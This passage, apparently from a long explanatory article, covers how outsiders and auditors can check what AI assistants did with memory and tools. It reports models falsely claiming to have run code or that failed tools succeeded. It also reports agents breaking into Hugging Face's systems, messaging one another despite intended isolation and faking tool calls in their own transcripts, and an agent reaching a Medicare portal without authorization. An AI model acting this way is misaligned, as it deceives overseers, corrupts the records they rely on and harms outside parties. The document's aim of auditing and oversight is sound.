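Google's guide to its ordinary code tool doesn't state how long the container lasts, so a test like this could measure it. The test won't work on the version described in Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API*, which can't read or write files. Google's newer managed agents, which carry out longer tasks, have reusable containers. According to Google's *Environments in managed agents*, a developer who sends the environment's ID gets back all its files and installed software. According to Agno, this works until the environment has been inactive for seven days, after which a request with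 that ID returns a "not found" error.

### Running the tool yourself

An assistant can also call tools on other companies' servers, often through connectors, which link it to services such as email or a calendar. If the tester runs the receiving server, she can again check her own log for the call.

Suppose the restaurant's owner sets up a booking tool and connects it to his assistant. The tool accepts a date, a time and a party size, and returns the available tables with a new code word for each request. He asks for a table for two on Friday at eight. The assistant replies that one is free and gives the code "Amber Kettle". His log shows that the server received one request, at 19:02, with the right date and party size, and returned the same code. Because the codes match, he can tell that the tool ran and that its output reached the model.

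An outsider who runs the tool can log each request and return a different code with each result. If the assistant says it checked but the log is empty, no request reached the tool. If the log has two requests, the code in the answer shows which result the model used.

The arguments, or the details the assistant sends with a request, can reveal more than its answer. Suppose the tool also has an optional notes field, and our user in Leeds connects her assistant to it. She asks for a table without mentioning food, but the request arrives with "vegetarian" in the notes. The word wasn't in her message, so it most likely came from memory. A never-told control, in which the assistant has never been told she is vegetarian, would show how often it adds the word anyway.

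The owner can't see requests to anyone else's server. If the assistant also asked a rival restaurant about Friday, his log would look the same. He also can't tell why a request arrived. The user may have asked for it, a web page may have contained an instruction that the model followed, or the service may have retried a request that appeared to have failed.

Testers can also use a log like this to check a bill, at least for their own tool. Sun and colleagues warn that providers of AI agents could make unnecessary tool calls, report calls that never happened, or quietly use a cheaper tool. If a provider reports 40 calls to the booking tool and the log shows 31, the tester can ask about the other nine.

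Code in a container can sometimes contact the tester's server too. OpenAI's *Containers* lists a network setting that blocks outside connections or allows them to chosen domains. A developer could allow her own domain and have the program send a random string to her server, which would give her evidence from outside OpenAI's systems that the code ran. This won't work with Anthropic's containers, which have no internet access.

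### Claims to have run code

None of these tests is necessary if the model has no tools, because any claim to have run code is false. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no code tool. The researchers questioned the model themselves and also used another language model to do so automatically. When asked for a prime number, o3 gave a number that wasn't prime and claimed to have tested it with a program. It then attributed the error to a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

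Three studies from 2026 measured false claims by models that did have tools, or that saw the results of tool calls.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models on tasks such as checking the weather or booking an appointment. Some models reported a result although no tool had run, at rates ranging from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% of runs for Hermes-3, a small open model. These rates are probably underestimates, because the automatic check missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

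Much of this came from the test software. In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model's call never ran, the model had written the call and a final answer in the same message. The software accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its own built-in calling format. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how the same models behave in a commercial product, but they do show that a call written in a model's output isn't proof that anything ran.

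Gurram also shows how a weak check can hide the problem. A scoring method that matched words rated 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct, while a stricter check of the calls and their returned values accepted 5.6%.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models claim success when they can see that a tool has failed. Each of the 100 invented tasks included a failed call, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program, and the researchers checked the replies by hand. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed success in 34.0% of replies and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25.0%.

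These figures depend heavily on the prompts. For the three larger models, the rate of false claims was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and close to zero when the user asked neutrally, mentioned urgency or expected a particular answer. Since the five kinds of prompt were equally common and the average was 28.5%, nearly all the other false claims must have come from the fifth kind, which pushed the model to conceal the failure. The study reports no second round of labelling, so we can't tell how often another reader would have disagreed with the labels.

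Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, varied the tool's response. They made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool for a fact such as an account balance, but the response was always unusable. In 14.10% of 688 tasks, the model gave an unsupported value or a false reason for not answering. When the tool reported an error, this never happened with the researchers' main prompt. When the tool reported "ok" but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", it happened 45.3% of the time.

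The 14.10% rate is an average over eight kinds of failure, only two of which the tool reported as errors, so a service whose tools report their errors should do better. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that models mostly report a visible failure honestly unless the user pushes them not to. Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.87% by adding one sentence that required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded.

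### Did the model invent it, or is the record wrong?

Sethi and colleagues count two different kinds of reply as fabrication. If a tool returns "#Zx!!" as a bank balance and marks the result as good, a model that answers "$4,182.30" has invented a number, while one that answers "#Zx!!" has copied the tool's bad result. A user who sees only a wrong answer can't tell whether the model or the tool is at fault.

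To separate the two, a tester needs the assistant's claim, the service's record of the call, and evidence independent of both. In each row below, the assistant says it ran the tool.

| Service's record | Independent evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No call | The hash is wrong | The model invented the run |
| No call | The hash is right | The record is incomplete |
| A successful call | The tester's server returned an unusable value marked "ok" | The tool's status was misleading, and the model may have added an invention |
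| A successful call | The tester's server received nothing | The record is wrong, or the service reused an earlier result |

A record can be incomplete for ordinary reasons. The developer may have forgotten to set OpenAI's `include` field. According to another thread title on OpenAI's community forum, the API drops the code's output when a request runs in the background, even with the field set. Anthropic's API can return a code call without its result if Claude calls one of the developer's own tools at the same time. It sends the result in a later response.

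A missing file also doesn't establish whether code ran. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 / o4-mini unable to output files with Code Interpreter tool*, a developer listed the files in a container and got an empty list. Another user replied that the code might have created the files but not delivered them. To check, a tester can have the program print the file's hash as soon as it saves the file.

The bill can't replace the record as evidence of whether code ran. Anthropic charges for container time when a request includes files, even if Claude runs no code, because it loads the files in advance. It doesn't charge separately for code when the request includes its current web search or fetch tools.

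Anthropic also signs images, audio and video that Claude produces in the container, and anyone can check the signature with free software. The signature is stronger evidence than a line in an API response because a developer can't easily forge it. But the signed statement is only that Claude provided the file and may have created or changed it, so it doesn't identify the code that ran. To know whether a trace of tool calls is complete, someone would have to compare it with the provider's logs.

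## What can only the provider's logs show?

Different parts of a provider's service write their own logs, and answering a question about memory or tools usually requires several of them. Suppose our user in Leeds asks for a restaurant again, and the service logs everything it does. The entries below are invented, and a real provider may combine some of these logs or not keep them at all.

| Log | Example of its contents |
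|---|---|
| Write log | 3 March: created note 17, "User is vegetarian" |
| Retrieval log | 19:02:11: returned notes 17 and 23 for request 88 |
| Context record | The complete input that the model received for request 88 |
| Tool log | 19:02:12: searched for "quiet vegetarian restaurant Leeds", ten results |
| Execution log | Every program, container and background job that started, with its network connections |
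| Deletion log | 9 May: removed note 17 from the live store; 12 May: removed it from the search index |

### A note that never surfaced

Suppose our user suspects that the service holds a note about an old illness but has never used it. Every outside test tries to get the assistant to use the note. If a test succeeds, she is wrong that the note never gets used. If it fails, the service may have no such note, or it may have one that her question didn't bring out.

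The write log would show whether the service created the note, and the live store would show whether the note is still there. The retrieval log would show whether any request had ever returned the note, but only if the log goes back to the note's creation. If the provider keeps that log for 30 days, it can rule out retrievals only for those 30 days.

*MemAudit* shows how much an auditor gains by inspecting the memory store. The study used 50 invented users, each with 31 hidden facts, such as a preference for blunt feedback, for 1,550 facts to recover in all. For each fact, a language model wrote an ordinary task that might bring the fact up without naming it, and a separate check rejected tasks that gave the answer away. Each simulated user then worked through the 31 tasks with an assistant, whose memory system selected what to save.

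Afterwards, a language model tried to reconstruct each fact twice, once from the whole store and once from the five records that the system's search returned. A model acting as judge scored each attempt from 0 to 1. In the table, a fact counts as recovered if the attempt scored at least 0.75.

| Memory system | Average score, whole store | Average score, five records | Facts recovered, whole store | Facts recovered, five records |
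|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message, word for word | 0.624 | 0.503 | 982 | 682 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts | 0.613 | 0.473 | 961 | 628 |
| A-Mem, which writes linked notes | 0.611 | 0.540 | 950 | 769 |
| Mem-T, which has a model trained to manage memory | 0.130 | 0.465 | 197 | 624 |

With Mem0, reading the whole store turned up 333 more facts than searching it did. An outsider who could only ask questions would probably have concluded that the system had never saved them. If the user disclosed a fact and it is missing from the whole store too, the system more likely failed to save it. Neither problem was visible in the assistant's work, because an assistant with no memory also completed 99.9% of the tasks.

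Mem-T did worse with full access because its store was too long for the model reading it. An auditor who receives a provider's complete logs could have the same problem.

Separating writing from retrieval is also harder than it sounds. *MemAudit* notes that a low score may not show whether the memory system failed to write the fact, the reader failed to extract it, or the judge misinterpreted the answer. The first row of the table suggests that this matters a lot. That system kept every message, so it can't have failed to write down anything the user said. Yet when the reader had the whole store, the study classed 481 facts as memory failures, meaning that the user had apparently disclosed them but the reader didn't recover them. Those errors must come from the reader, the judge or the check for disclosure. When people rechecked 30 of the study's supposed memory failures, they confirmed that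 the user had disclosed the fact in only 22.

### A note in the context

An auditor needs the context record to establish that note 17 was in the context for request 88. The retrieval log is slightly weaker evidence, because the service might retrieve ten notes and then drop three to save space.

An outside test can't show which stored note the assistant used for an answer. If a user's saved memory and her chat summary both say she is vegetarian, the assistant can give the same answer from either. She can ask it to print its context now, but the output won't show what the context contained last Tuesday.

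Even the context record doesn't show that the note caused the recommendation. Answers vary by chance, so testing this requires running the request many times with and without the note, keeping the model and the rest of the context the same. Suppose the assistant recommends a vegetarian restaurant in 92 of 100 runs with the note and 31 of 100 without it. The note clearly makes a difference, but about 31 of the 92 recommendations would probably have been vegetarian anyway. The odds that the note was responsible for the one our user received are therefore only about two to one.

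Duplicate information can hide a note's effect. If the context also contains a summary saying that she avoids meat, removing note 17 alone may not change the response, even if removing both would. The tester should therefore read the whole context first. For a consumer app such as ChatGPT, only the provider can run this test exactly. Our user can switch memory off, but that removes all her notes at once.

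### A search that left no trace in the answer

Suppose the assistant recommends a restaurant near the station and shows no sources. It may have searched the web, received ten results and discarded them all. The user would see the same reply if it had never searched. A restaurant's server log would help only if the assistant's fetcher had requested a page from that restaurant's site.

The tool log would show the search and its results, and the context record would show whether the results reached the model. If the service filtered them out first, these two logs are enough to establish that the results didn't influence the model's choice of restaurant. If the model received the results but didn't mention them, they may still have influenced its choice, and the provider would have to rerun the request without them to find out.

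### Nothing else ran

The claim that an assistant ran one search and nothing else rules out every other action by the service. A tester can detect a particular extra action, such as a second call to her own server, but she can't monitor every program on the provider's computers.

A tool log with a single entry doesn't prove the claim either, because it may include only the calls that the model requested. A background job could have written a new memory after the reply, or the service could have run code to filter the search results. The auditor needs execution logs from every system that handled the request. She also needs a reason, apart from the logs, to believe that nothing on those systems can run without creating an entry.

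### Erased everywhere

Our user's deletion tests can reveal a copy only if the assistant still reads it, so they can't reveal one in a backup, a monitoring log or a disabled part of the store.

A deletion log can show when each system removed a note that the user is vegetarian, but it covers only the places where the provider listed the note as stored. If that list omits a summary the service wrote from the note, every entry in the log can be marked "done" while the summary still contains the information. An auditor therefore needs a list of every system that receives user data, including those that write new text from it.

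The logs can preserve information after the store has lost it. For example, a write log may still contain the words "User is vegetarian". Logging only the note's number avoids this, but then an auditor can't tell from the log what the note said.

### Two companies, two sets of records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had records of what happened on its own servers and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and the messages they had left for one another on an internal server. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

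According to OpenAI's technical report, the company began investigating its own agents after a security alert on 19 July. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face login credentials in files the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. From these matches, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

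METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Only OpenAI's records could show what the agents had written to each other. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They were unpaid, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

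The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data from the company. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Even if these were all genuine, they could have given a distorted picture because they over-represented the agents most involved in the attack. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board.

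METR then checked the data for gaps by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, most transcripts were missing some activity, so METR had only a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.

More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately faked, so the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Logs that a company hands over unaltered can therefore still contain false entries if the system that produced them could tamper with its own record.

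Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when?

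In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorized access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Most dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The interval before the report to the Cyber Security Centre comes from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

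| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email in its daily check. |
| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the reported weakness is real. |
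| 15 September | The agency reports the incident to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. |
| 19 September | By now, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity offices know. |
| Later in September | The prime minister announces the breach in New York. |

Evidence can go unnoticed in a provider's logs for a long time if nobody knows what to search for. OpenAI had a record of the agent's run from the start, but took almost two months to find the incident. Its review covered billions of agent runs. The week before a later parliamentary hearing, the company said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents of this kind, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

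OpenAI waited another four weeks before telling Services Australia. OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told the hearing that the company should have shared partial information sooner. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email.

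Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government started a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. If the portal server's own records still exist, investigators can use them to check OpenAI's account of what its agent read and wrote.

The early public account was incomplete. In September, the deputy prime minister said the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared normal. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government sites, including the Medicare portal, and that some of the data was non-public.

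### How outsiders obtain logs

The emails behind the Medicare timeline became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. They show what the government knew and when, but they aren't OpenAI's logs. To get the logs, an outsider usually needs the help of a court or regulator, or the company's consent.

On 13 May 2025, in the US copyright case *New York Times v. OpenAI*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A ChatGPT user could therefore delete a chat and see it disappear while OpenAI kept a copy for the case. The general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs already saved remained available for the litigation.

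In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations went into a confidential legal process, so our user can't search them for her own chats. They suit the question in that case, whether ChatGPT copied news articles, but a conversation alone wouldn't show which memories the service had placed in the context.

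Someone suing over an assistant's memory could ask for retrieval logs and context records. They would need to act quickly, because a company can't produce logs it has already routinely deleted.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from providers. If these aren't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, including through independent experts, and request access through an API or other technical means. The Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

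These powers are for checking compliance with the Act and investigating serious risks, so they don't entitle our user to her own retrieval log. A data protection authority is the more natural place to complain about the handling of one person's data. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can demand access to all the personal data and information it needs for its work, so it can ask for records that a user's export leaves out.

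Consent can be faster than either, but the company sets the terms. After the Hugging Face breach, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants answered, including which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

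In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Both commitments are voluntary, and neither gives users a right to see their own logs. An evaluator inside the company could notice a gap and ask for more data, as METR did. But if company staff still choose which records she sees, she will have the same problem METR had with its first set of transcripts. She would be better placed if she could search the logs herself.

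### Hash chains

Once an outsider has the logs, she needs to know whether anyone has changed them. A hash chain helps by including the hash of each entry in the next one:

hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ joined to hₙ₋₁)

Suppose entry 412 records that the service retrieved our user's vegetarian note. If the provider edits or removes that entry after she complains, hash 412 and every later hash change. An auditor who received the latest hash before the complaint can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches that hash.

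The auditor needs the earlier copy of the hash to detect whether the provider has changed entry 412, recalculated the rest of the chain and presented the result as the original. The provider could also give different chains to different auditors, so they should compare hashes or insist that the provider publish them.

A hash-chained log can allow deletion if the provider stores the note's text elsewhere and puts only a hash of it in the log. The provider should add a long random value to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone with access to the log could hash "User is vegetarian" and check for a match. When the user deletes the note, the provider deletes both the text and the random value, and the chain can still be verified.

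A hash chain protects only entries that exist. If the service retrieves a note without writing an entry, the chain will have no gap. The chain also doesn't ensure that an entry is true, so it would have preserved the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts along with the real ones.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check which program is running on a provider's computer. A special processor isolates the program from the rest of the machine, hashes it, and signs the hash with a key that stays inside the processor. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of a program she has reviewed.

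Suppose an auditor has approved a memory program that logs every retrieval, and a chip in the server hashes the program running there. If the provider substitutes a version that leaves retrievals of note 17 out of the log, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and her own reading of the program. The check also doesn't cover other computers, so a second server without such a chip could read the same notes and log nothing.

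In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite a slowdown of about 20% for running models with attestation on NVIDIA's H100 processors. They argue that equipment is the larger obstacle, because only some NVIDIA processors support attestation and many providers use other chips.

### Proofs on random requests

IMMACULATE checks whether a provider ran the model it advertises and reported the right number of tokens, but requires proof for only a small random sample of requests.

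The provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model, which commits the provider to that model without revealing it. For every reply, the provider records the scores from which the model chose each token and sends the user a hash of those scores. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and identifies herself only after the replies arrive. The provider then has to prove how far the recorded scores were from those the committed model would have produced for the same tokens.

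Small differences are normal because processors round numbers slightly differently. Substituting a smaller, cheaper model produces much larger differences, and using less precise arithmetic produces intermediate ones. In tests on open models, the method flagged 42% to 99% of replies from a smaller substitute model, depending on the models and questions, and 1.3% to 10.3% of replies generated with less precise arithmetic.

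Even a low detection rate can be enough over many requests. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the method detects 1% of the affected replies. Each audited request then has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the cheating. The chance that at least one of 3,000 audits exposes it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

An honest provider could fail an audit by chance. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 requests would cause a false alarm. They extrapolated this figure because they tested only thousands of requests and saw no false alarms. As a precaution, they suggest allowing up to three flagged replies a day. This lowers the chance of catching the cheating provider on any given day to roughly one in three, but it would almost certainly be caught within a month.

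The extra recording slowed the researchers' servers by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original reply, which is tolerable only because so few requests need one. The prototype generated its proofs in an isolated environment on an Intel processor, so it still depends on trusted hardware, though not on attested graphics processors.

IMMACULATE assumes that the provider cheats to save or make money, and so has to cheat often to make it worthwhile. A provider that wanted to hide one embarrassing retrieval would need to cheat only once. If it cheated on one request in 10,000, the auditor would need about three million audits for the same 95% chance of catching it.

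The method also covers only the model's computation, not its memory or tools. The proof starts from the prompt that the auditor sent, but a product such as ChatGPT adds saved memories and hidden instructions, so the provider would also have to commit to the whole context. A proof could then show that the model used that context, but not that the service had logged every search and retrieval it made.

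### Looking for missing entries

An auditor can sometimes find a missing entry by checking another record of the same event, as METR did when it traced messages back to transcripts. The restaurant's owner could do this with his booking tool by checking that the provider's tool log contains every call his server received. He can make this comparison only because those calls left the provider's systems. The service reads our user's vegetarian note entirely on the provider's own computers, so any second record of that event would also have to come from the provider.
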